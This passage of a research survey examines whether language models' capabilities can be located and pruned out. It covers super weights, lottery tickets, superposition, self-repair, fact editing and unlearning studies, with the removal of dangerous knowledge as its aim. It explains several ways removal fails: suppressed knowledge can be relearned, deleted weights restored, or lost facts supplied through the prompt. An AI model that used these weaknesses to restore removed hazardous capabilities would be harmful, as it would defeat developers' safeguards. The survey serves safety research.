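These percentages depend on the pruning method as well as the network. Sun and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-7B to the same 50% sparsity using several older pruning scores, and its perplexity ranged from 17 to 349. A better method could find more redundancy, so every figure in the table is a lower bound on what the network could lose.

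### Do models trained on more data have less to spare?

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. If what the models learn from the extra text fills capacity that was once spare, older results overstate how much of a current model is redundant. Gromov and colleagues suggested that this heavier training was one reason their smaller models tolerated less pruning. But smaller models also have fewer layers, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

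*Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity (OWL)* (2024), which introduces a method that prunes some layers more heavily than others, reports figures that also suggest models trained on more text per weight lose more when pruned. After SparseGPT deleted 70% of the weights, perplexity was 26.30 for LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, and 10.45 for the largest. The smallest had been trained on about seven times as much text per weight, but size is again a confounder. The paper also includes OPT-6.7B, a Meta model about as big as LLaMA-7B but trained on less than a third as much text. Pruning raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity from about 10.9 to 20.29, a factor of 1.9, and LLaMA-7B's from 5.68 to 26.30, a factor of 4.6, so LLaMA-7B started well ahead and ended up worse. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in design and vocabulary.

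But there is some evidence that training creates redundancy, at least at first. Michel and colleagues pruned a small German-to-English translation model at every stage of its training. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of attention heads removed, as if all of them mattered about equally. After ten passes, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score. A network may first concentrate its work in a few parts, then use the rest if training continues for long enough. Testing this would require training one design on increasing amounts of text and pruning it at each stage, which Gromov and colleagues proposed but didn't do.

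How much of a network can be deleted matters for removing capabilities, but having less slack wouldn't clearly make removal easier or harder. A model with no slack would have fewer spare weights to take over a deleted skill, but its other skills would probably depend more on the weights that held that skill.

### Super weights

Some parts of a language model have no backup. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. When they restored that weight and deleted 7,000 other very large ones, some of them larger, average accuracy was 69.22%.

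The super weight sits in the second half of an early layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each word separately. It multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one, which the running total passed between layers then carries through every later layer, whatever the prompt. This helps keep the probability of filler words low. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous signal by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must do something else too. Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they examined, and fine-tuning a model to follow instructions left them in the same positions.

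Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the published positions wrecked all five models they tried from the original list. In five other models they zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this test can't show that, because deleting 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B had already shown that size is a poor way to find a super weight. The five other models may have super weights that nobody has located.

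*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that models differ. Removing one channel (a single position in the running total) from LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in blanks instead of going from left to right, reduced the model to repeating itself. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowered its accuracy on school mathematics. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin et al. (2026) masked the top candidates for critical neurons in turn and found that masking 3 to 10 of them could destroy a model's language ability.

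Many leading models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its average score on five hard tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing 10 experts at random left it at 75.53. They found the ten by looking for extreme outputs in early layers, the same kind of signal that super weights produce. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the company Ceramic AI, found that zeroing single weights inside three such experts in a Qwen3 model made its output incoherent. Three other mixture-of-experts models still produced normal text when he zeroed their candidate weights.

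Random deletion shows how much a typical part of a network matters, but it can't rule out rare critical parts. If ten experts out of 15,677 are critical, deleting ten at random has only about a 0.6% chance of hitting any of them. A researcher could repeat the test dozens of times and wrongly conclude that no expert matters. Similarly, if a dangerous skill depended on a handful of weights, random pruning would almost always miss them.

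Random deletion does harm once enough of the network is removed. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) found that a model improved on most tasks when a search chose only four experts to keep in each layer. When the four were chosen at random, accuracy was low and erratic.

Deleting super weights is no use for removing one capability, because everything the model does depends on them. It may not even remove the model's knowledge. Removing the super weights from the open model OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but the model still chose the right answer to 60.5% of easy science questions, down from 73.3% and far above the 25% expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can rank four given answers correctly long after it has lost the ability to write. A model that outputs nonsense may therefore still have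 most of its knowledge, and anyone who restores the few deleted weights can use it again.

They also trained OLMo-1B on the science questions while allowing only its largest weights, which they took to be its super weights, to change. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18%. This is relevant to relearning because it shows that the weights a model most depends on are not necessarily the ones through which it learns, and that training a few thousand arbitrary weights can be enough to improve a skill it already has.

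### Lottery tickets

If a tenth of a network is enough to do the job, it seems wasteful to train the other nine-tenths. But engineers who trained small, sparse networks from scratch usually got worse results than engineers who trained a large network and then pruned it. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the large network had contained a small one that could have learned the task alone. Their procedure was:

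1. Give a network random starting weights, θ₀, and save a copy.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the smallest weights. Record which ones survive in a mask m, a list with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight deleted.
4. Set each surviving weight back to its value in θ₀. The result is the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item.
5. Train this subnetwork by itself, keeping the deleted weights at zero.
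6. For comparison, train the same subnetwork from new random weights, θ₀′, so that only the starting values differ.

The subnetwork in step 5 is a winning ticket if it becomes as accurate as the full network without needing more training. The name comes from the idea that a large random network contains so many subnetworks, each like a lottery ticket, that at least one happens to start with weights that suit the task.

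The best results came from repeating steps 2 to 4 and deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. On a digit-reading network with 266,000 weights, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets were at least as accurate as the full network until 3.6% of the weights were left. These gains depended on the original starting values. With new random values, the same 21% subnetwork took 2.51 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, tickets from three networks were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full versions.

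Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further in training than the others did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply started close to their final values. They also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training works by finding a well-initialized subnetwork and training it. People who cite the lottery ticket hypothesis as proof that a trained network's ability is located in a small part of it are relying on this broader conjecture.

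### Rewinding to an early point in training

The experiment failed on larger networks. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, is about 76.1% accurate. Its pruned subnetwork reached 73.7% when reset to the original starting weights and 73.4% with new random weights. A randomly chosen subnetwork reached 73.1%, so the supposed ticket beat these alternatives by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that subnetworks performed better when they rewound the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, rather than to their values before training. For ResNet-50, they rewound to the fifth pass through the data, 5.5% of the way into training, and the subnetwork then matched the full network.

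Their explanation concerns the randomness of training, in which a network sees its examples in a shuffled order. They made two copies of a network, trained the copies on different orders, and ended up with two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. Then they tested the blends in between:

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier of about zero means that the two copies reached the same valley of the loss, so the order of the data made no important difference. A high barrier means that they found different solutions, and mixing them gives a network that works badly. For most of the networks, blending two copies made before any training gave a network that did no better than guessing. Copies made a few percent of the way into training (20% for the full ResNet-50) ended up in the same valley. At high sparsity, subnetworks matched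 the full network only when they had become stable, meaning that their copies also ended up in the same valley.

In larger networks, then, a winning ticket is partly a product of training. It emerges only after a short early phase that determines which solution the network will reach. The original idea that a lucky subnetwork already exists among the random weights is therefore hard to defend for any network of practical size.

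Frankle and colleagues also measured what share of their weights two networks trained on the same photographs could lose early in training and still learn to full accuracy. ResNet-20, with 274,000 weights, could lose 20% at random, or up to 87% if a pruning method was used to select them. A version of VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights could lose 83% at random, or almost 99% with selection. Because the larger network could lose a greater share on the same task, redundancy seems to depend largely on a network's size relative to what it has to learn. A language model has to learn an enormous amount, so there is no reason to expect figures from image classifiers to carry over.

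### Random restarts and supermasks

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) pruned networks, reset the remaining weights to new random values, and trained the networks again. For several methods that delete whole neurons or filters, these networks performed as well as or better than networks that had kept and fine-tuned their old weights. In these cases, pruning had found a good size and shape for the network, but the particular weights it kept mattered little.

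Liu and colleagues disagree with Frankle and Carbin less than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its individual weights and still match the original network when retrained from new random values. Frankle and Carbin got the same result at that sparsity, but starting values began to matter when they pruned further. By raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found "winning tickets", subnetworks that train well from their original starting values, with as little as 1.5% of the weights. Networks of that size did much worse when restarted from random values. Good starting values apparently matter only when very few weights remain.

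Both experiments measured the network's accuracy after full training on all the data. For someone removing a capability, how fast accuracy comes back matters more. A network that has kept 20% of its trained weights might recover in a hundredth of the time that a randomly initialized one needs, even if both end up equally accurate. Liu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that the weights left after pruning retain some of what the network had learned.

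A network with random weights can perform a task far better than chance if the right weights are deleted, even though the rest are never trained. The choice of which weights to keep is called a supermask. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found one such network that classified 86% of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%, and another that classified 41% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave every weight a score and kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. They used gradients to adjust the scores but left the weights at their random values. Inside a large random network, they found a subnetwork about as accurate on ImageNet as a conventionally trained ResNet-34. Mathematicians have since proved that a sufficiently large random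 network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network.

The random network couldn't recognise photographs without the mask, because all of the learning went into choosing the mask. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, and choosing a good one takes data and computation, just as choosing good weights does.

Supermasks undermine the common argument that a network's ability is located in the smallest subnetwork that can perform it. A good enough search can find a working subnetwork even in random weights, which have learned nothing. Suppose a researcher searches a language model for the smallest subnetwork that can still answer questions about viruses, and finds one with 5% of the weights. This shows only that the 5% is sufficient after the search. To show that the model relies on it, the researcher would have to delete that 5% and see whether the skill disappears,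 and also check whether the other 95% contains a second subnetwork that works equally well.

Lottery ticket experiments have a similar limitation. They show that a small subnetwork can learn a task, but not whether the large network's ability is located in that subnetwork after training. They also test everything the network was trained to do, such as telling ten digits apart. None of these experiments tried to separate one skill from thousands of others in the same weights, which is what removing a dangerous capability requires.

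### What compressed networks forget

Pruning can change a network a good deal without changing its average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained many copies of an image classifier at several levels of sparsity, then looked for images on which the pruned copies' most common answer differed from that of the intact copies. Overall accuracy was similar, so the differences were concentrated in a small set of images. These were often atypical or of poor quality, and people also found them harder to classify. Pruning did the most damage to kinds of image that were rare in the training data.

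Rare images can include images of people from minority groups. Iofinova (2026), in *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, pruned networks that label attributes of celebrities' faces, such as a big nose or an oval face, and found that bias grew as the networks became sparser. One of her measures of bias was how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group, for example by predicting a big nose too readily for men. She traced most of the effect to marginal cases. Sparse networks are less certain, and when an image is ambiguous, a network tends to rely on which attributes and groups usually occur together.

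Pruning seems to damage a language model's recall of facts before its ability to use information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that deleting more than about 30% of the weights substantially reduced models' ability to recall facts from their training. Models could lose 60–70% of their weights before they became much worse at finding an answer in a supplied text or picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The same difference appeared when large models were compared with smaller unpruned ones. This suggests that storing facts takes many weights, whereas looking things up in a prompt is a general procedure that needs far fewer.

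When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, the model lost reasoning before knowledge. Its scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as they removed any layers. Its knowledge, as measured by MMLU, held up until almost half the layers were gone.

Two differences probably account for this. Gromov and colleagues deleted deep layers, and they suspect that models store knowledge mostly in the shallow ones, while Jin and colleagues removed some of the weights throughout the network. The studies also used different tests, and picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it without seeing any. What a model loses first depends on which parts are deleted and how the model is tested, so neither study establishes a fixed order in which abilities fail.

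The harm from pruning also depends on how difficult the task is. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that small weights, which magnitude pruning treats as worthless, hold knowledge that hard tasks need. They report that performance on these tasks falls steadily as more of the small weights are deleted, and that the loss is irreversible. An engineer who tests a pruned model only on easy questions may miss this loss and conclude that half of the model's weights were redundant.

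Perplexity can be even more misleading. When Su and colleagues removed the ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, too small an increase to count as a failure in many compression papers. Its score on a competition mathematics exam fell from 79.33 to 0, and its score on a programming test also fell to 0. Most words in an encyclopedia article are easy to predict, and a model can still predict them after losing the ability to reason through hundreds of steps.

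This sounds promising for removing dangerous capabilities. A long cyberattack needs sustained reasoning, and detailed knowledge of pathogens is presumably rare in training data and hard to recall. Pruning seems to damage abilities like these first. A result from the layer experiments is even more encouraging. After Gromov and colleagues deleted so many layers that MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing, healing on web text brought the model's general text prediction back to near its original level, but it did not restore the knowledge needed for the exam, and scores stayed at the level of guessing.

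But the healing used only 164 or 328 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text. Nobody tried to restore the lost knowledge with a few thousand examples on the right subject, as someone trying to undo a removal would. The deletion was also indiscriminate. A model that guesses on every MMLU subject has lost history and law along with virology. When the loss is uneven, it depends on traits such as how rare or difficult the knowledge is, not on how dangerous it is. Knowledge of an uncommon disease is about as rare and difficult as knowledge of how to spread one, so pruning that destroys the dangerous knowledge this way will probably destroy the medical knowledge too.

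If Jin and colleagues are right that a pruned model can still use information in its prompt after losing facts from its weights, a user could replace lost facts about a pathogen by pasting in a textbook. Removing knowledge from the weights therefore offers the most protection when the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere.

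## Is a capability stored in one place?

Some neurons respond to a single recognisable concept, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A network with polysemantic neurons has distributed storage, which means that it spreads each ability over many weights, and each of those weights also serves other abilities. This makes a capability such as virology harder to prune than if it had its own neurons, which an engineer could delete while leaving everything else alone.

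### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is about viruses. A layer of two neurons outputs two numbers, so it seems to have room for two features. It can hold three if each feature gets a direction instead of a neuron. Here are three directions spaced 120° apart:

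A = (0.97, 0.26), B = (−0.71, 0.71), C = (−0.26, −0.97)

When a feature is present, the layer outputs its direction. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each number in that output by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1. The checks for B and C both give −0.5, which becomes zero, so the result is correct for all three features.

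The scheme breaks down when features occur together. If A and B are both present, each check gives only 0.5, and if all three are present, the directions cancel out and every check gives zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it could store extra ones with some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes rare features as good candidates for superposition. Hazardous knowledge is presumably rare in training text, so it may be especially likely to share neurons with other features.

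The table shows how strongly the next layer detects each feature, when it occurs alone, after different deletions.

| Feature | Intact | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted | Direction A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

Suppose A is the dangerous feature. Deleting neuron 1 removes all but a trace of A, along with half of B. Deleting neuron 2 barely affects A and nearly destroys C. Neither deletion removes any feature completely.

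The last column shows what happens if someone knows A's exact direction and subtracts everything along it. A disappears completely, but B and C each lose a quarter of their strength because their directions overlap with A's. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so any two features can overlap much less than this, but there are also many more features to damage.

### The parity experiment

In a language model, it's hard to say where one skill ends and another begins. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented skills with exact boundaries. Its networks read a string of 24 ones and zeros. The first six are control bits, numbered 0 to 5, and each has three of the remaining 18 as its task bits. When only control bit 0 is on, the network must work out whether that bit's three task bits contain an odd number of ones. When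 control bits 0, 1 and 2 are all on, it must do this for their nine task bits together.

The networks were trained on two families of skills. One was the simple skills 0, 1 and 2 plus their combination, and the other was the simple skills 3, 4 and 5 plus theirs. The families have no task bits in common, so the problem doesn't require them to share neurons.

The combined skills are very hard to learn without the simple ones. In a larger version of the task, 27 of 40 networks learned a combination of four simple skills within 2 billion examples when they also trained on the simple skills. None of the 40 did when trained on the combination alone. The researchers could therefore test whether a combined skill had survived pruning by training the pruned network on that skill alone for 1,000 steps, which is too short to learn it from scratch. If accuracy recovered, some of the original mechanism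 must have remained.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep the first combined skill and remove the second. They disabled each hidden neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted skill changed, and deleted neurons starting with the least important. They pruned as far as they could while brief training could still restore the wanted skill to 98% accuracy. At that point, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. Some neurons had high importance scores for skills in both families, so pruning to protect one family also protected parts of the other.

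The researchers tried five network widths and five random seeds, which set the starting weights, and the results varied. In some networks the two skills were separate enough that pruning permanently removed the unwanted one, while in others they were thoroughly mixed. The paper doesn't report how many networks were in each group. Because of this variation, a developer who successfully prunes a skill from one model can't assume the same procedure will work on another, even one with the same design and training data.

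The remedy was to train the network further with a penalty called the group lasso, which pushes it to use fewer neurons. The training minimises

loss on the wanted skill + λ · Σ_g √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A more common penalty, on the plain sum of squared weights, pulls more weakly as weights shrink, so they rarely reach zero. The square root keeps the pull on each neuron constant however small its weights become. A neuron that does too little for the wanted skill therefore shrinks towards zero as a unit.

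After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network harder without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of sparsity. So a fairly simple method can undo entanglement between skills. But the method protects only what is in its training data. Michaud and colleagues wanted a model with one skill and no others, whereas a developer removing a dangerous capability usually wants to keep everything else. The developer would have to run the penalised training on data covering everything worth keeping, and any neuron that those abilities shared with the dangerous one would survive.

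The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. The loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but brief retraining on Python brought it back down. Not counting the data used to train the original model, this took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. The group lasso worked less well here. It made the model easier to prune, but pruning directly and then retraining was more efficient.

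After retraining, it made little difference which parts of the model had been deleted. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the running total that passes between layers. When they chose the parts by a first-order saliency score, the model regained its original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. When they chose at random, the loss at the same step was 1.301. This fits the idea that no separate set of "Python neurons" exists, but the evidence is weak because the scores may have been poor. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effects of deletion was 0.80 for neurons but 0.05 for dimensions of the running total. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost other skills.

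### Self-repair

Ablation is the usual way to find out where a network stores something. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the method can be misleading because language models partly compensate for the damage, even without retraining.

Researchers studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 short factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and each layer adds to a running total that determines these scores. The researchers could therefore measure a layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer. They could also ablate the layer, by replacing its output with the one it produced on a different prompt, and measure how far the final score fell.

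For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. Without compensation from later layers, the fall should be at least as large as that contribution, since ablation may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 10 points lowered the score by only about 3.

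When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, two changes later in the network helped compensate for the loss. Another attention layer a little further on often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when that answer was weaker.

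Only the first of these causes suggests that the model has a backup copy of the fact. The second works more like a thermostat and doesn't require one. Late in the network, almost all of the compensation came from the second cause, so the 70% figure doesn't measure the share of facts that a model stores twice.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, makes ablation a poor guide to which components matter. It may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most attention heads from a translation model, one at a time, with no significant effect. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal. Ranking components by the damage from ablating them could therefore place some of those most important to a dangerous capability too low. Repeating the ranking after each deletion would help,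 because a backup becomes detectable once the component it replaces is gone.

It is unclear why networks compensate for lost layers. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, can't be the cause here because this model was trained without it. The study covers only whole layers in one model on simple factual recall, so it doesn't establish how well a model would compensate for the loss of a complex skill.

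### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Even if researchers could find a fact reliably, its location might not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with causal tracing, a popular way of locating facts. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the landmark's name lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then copies the internal signals from a few layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers, those layers were carrying the fact.

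Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing a single layer. ROME was designed to edit an early layer because tracing had, on average, located facts there. But its average score for replacing facts was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

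The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This was a somewhat weak test of tracing, because ROME worked so well in most layers that success hardly varied. But the finding held for other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

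Information may build up across many layers of a model, so an edit to one layer could override what the others contribute. That would help someone correcting a model's mistakes, but it is a problem for someone removing dangerous knowledge, because the model could stop giving the right answer while the fact is still in its weights.

### The best case for localization

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but argue that a better account of how models recall facts does help. In their account, early feed-forward layers look up facts about the subject and add them to the running total. Later components then extract the fact the prompt asks for and turn it into an answer. Methods that look for effects on the output tend to find this extraction stage. Damaging it blocks one route to the fact, but a differently worded question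 may reach the fact by another route.

To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. Then they fine-tuned only those layers to give false sports for 16 or 64 of the athletes, and compared the result with edits of similar size to other parts of the model. They did this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

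When the question format changed to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer at least 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. After edits guided by causal tracing, classifiers could still identify almost all of the original sports from the early layers.

The relearning test is the most relevant to removing capabilities. Guo and colleagues retrained each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. A model can't infer one athlete's sport from another's, so any improvement on the second half had to come from knowledge still in the model. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

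This is the strongest evidence that editing the right location makes removal more durable, but it comes from one task. On another sports task, all the models relearned too easily for the comparison to be informative, and on a broader set of facts, none of them relearned, regardless of where they were edited. The researchers also chose the lookup layers by hand, using a method that depended on having only three possible sports. Finding where a model looks up an athlete's sport is a much smaller problem than finding everything it uses to plan a cyberattack.

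### Planting knowledge in a known place

A failed attempt at localized removal is hard to interpret, because the researchers may have picked the wrong weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors, so the models couldn't have known the facts beforehand. They taught each model 90% of the material in the normal way, then taught it the remaining 10% while allowing only a randomly chosen tenth of its value vectors to change. Value vectors are rows of weights in the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts.

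Next they tried to remove that last 10% by changing either only the vectors that held it or an equal number of other vectors. Using the true location made no significant difference. This held for four unlearning methods on two models, whether the researchers compared the balance between forgetting and retention throughout the process or compared results at a fixed level of retained ability. In a preliminary test, three existing localization methods had already done worse than a random choice of vectors.

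Lee and colleagues concluded that there may be no unique set of weights that has to change. Their experiment supports this for the model's outputs, but not for the knowledge that remains in its weights. When they changed only the other vectors, the vectors holding the knowledge kept their trained values. The model stopped giving the answers because the changes blocked them, and undoing those changes would bring the answers back. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing knowledge selectively doesn't depend on finding where it is stored, although suppressing it durably might.

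Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LACUNA*. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5% of the weights. The models couldn't memorise the details well enough with only 1% or 2%.

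They then used three leading unlearning methods to make the models forget half of the groups, and scored each method on whether it had changed the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight holding the information ranks above one that doesn't on a measure of how the method changed it. A perfect method would score 1, and one whose changes were unrelated to where the information was stored would score 0.5. The three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, even though the best of them, SimNPO, had almost stopped the models from giving out the details. An earlier benchmark, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), found something similar in ordinary models. Unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encoded a concept, while ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge.

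Boglioni and colleagues also built a method that was given the location of the weights holding the information and changed only those. It scored about 0.91. When they trained the models further on details of other people, the models edited with this method leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while this method never lowered it by more than 1.5.

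This gives some support, though not conclusive, to the view that removal lasts when it changes the right weights. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO withstood the further training equally well, despite being poor at targeting those weights. The informed method also used a different training objective from the others, so location wasn't the only difference. A cleaner test would apply the same objective to the right weights and to an equal number of random ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then measure how quickly each model relearned.

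In both studies, the researchers also knew where the knowledge was because they had put it there. A developer won't know this, and after ordinary training there may be no small set of weights to find.

### Entanglement and collateral damage

How much a capability overlaps with others may matter as much as where it is stored. In the three-feature example, removing A's direction weakened B and C by a quarter only because their directions overlapped with A's. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether overlap has the same effect on real knowledge in language models.

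Researchers trained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. Under their method, articles on biology could change only a small reserved set of weights, and the model had to process a sample of the other articles with that set switched off. They used this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. The longer a model trained this way, the further apart its internal representations of biology and other subjects ended up, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

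The researchers then tried to remove biology from all six models with three standard unlearning methods, none of which used information about how the models were trained. They compared the damage to other subjects once each model had forgotten the same amount of biology. With two of the methods, including the one Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, the damage was about four times as large in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With the third, it was about 1.3 times as large, a difference small enough to be partly noise.

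Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the model itself. Here only the model changed, so this is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. The test is imperfect, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, because the special training may have changed other things about the models too. It was designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, so the separated models probably differed in where they stored biology as well as in how much it overlapped with other subjects.

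The unlearning methods harmed performance in subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, more than in unrelated ones. Some of that damage may be avoidable, because the methods had no examples from these related subjects to preserve. A developer removing knowledge of pathogens could add medical examples to the retain set, the data used to preserve other abilities. But the closer a subject is to the target, the more features the two are likely to share, and the added examples can protect medicine only by protecting those shared features too.

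## Can a dangerous capability be pruned out of a language model?

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes pruning from unlearning because pruning "does not selectively target knowledge". Selective pruning tries to target an unwanted capability by scoring each neuron or weight on both a forget set and a retain set, then deleting those that matter mainly for that capability.

Pruning can remove a dangerous capability only if the capability depends on a small part of the network and that part does little else. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) states both conditions as hypotheses about hazardous capabilities. They may not hold, and how close researchers have come to meeting them depends heavily on what they tried to remove.

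### Deleting the neurons that handle code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They measured how active each neuron was on code and on other text, taking the average size of its output and ignoring the sign. Then they computed

score = average activity on code / (average activity on other text + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. A neuron that averages 2 on both scores about 1 and is safer from deletion, although it is busier on code. The method needs no gradients, and the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. But activity is only a rough guide to saliency, because a neuron can be very active and have little effect on the answer.

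They deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each cut. This worked slightly better than one large cut, as we would expect if other neurons take over from deleted ones.

Researchers tried to prune coding ability out of four families of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning lowered accuracy at predicting the next piece of code by about 80%, but it also lowered accuracy on general text by 20%. If they stopped when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%.

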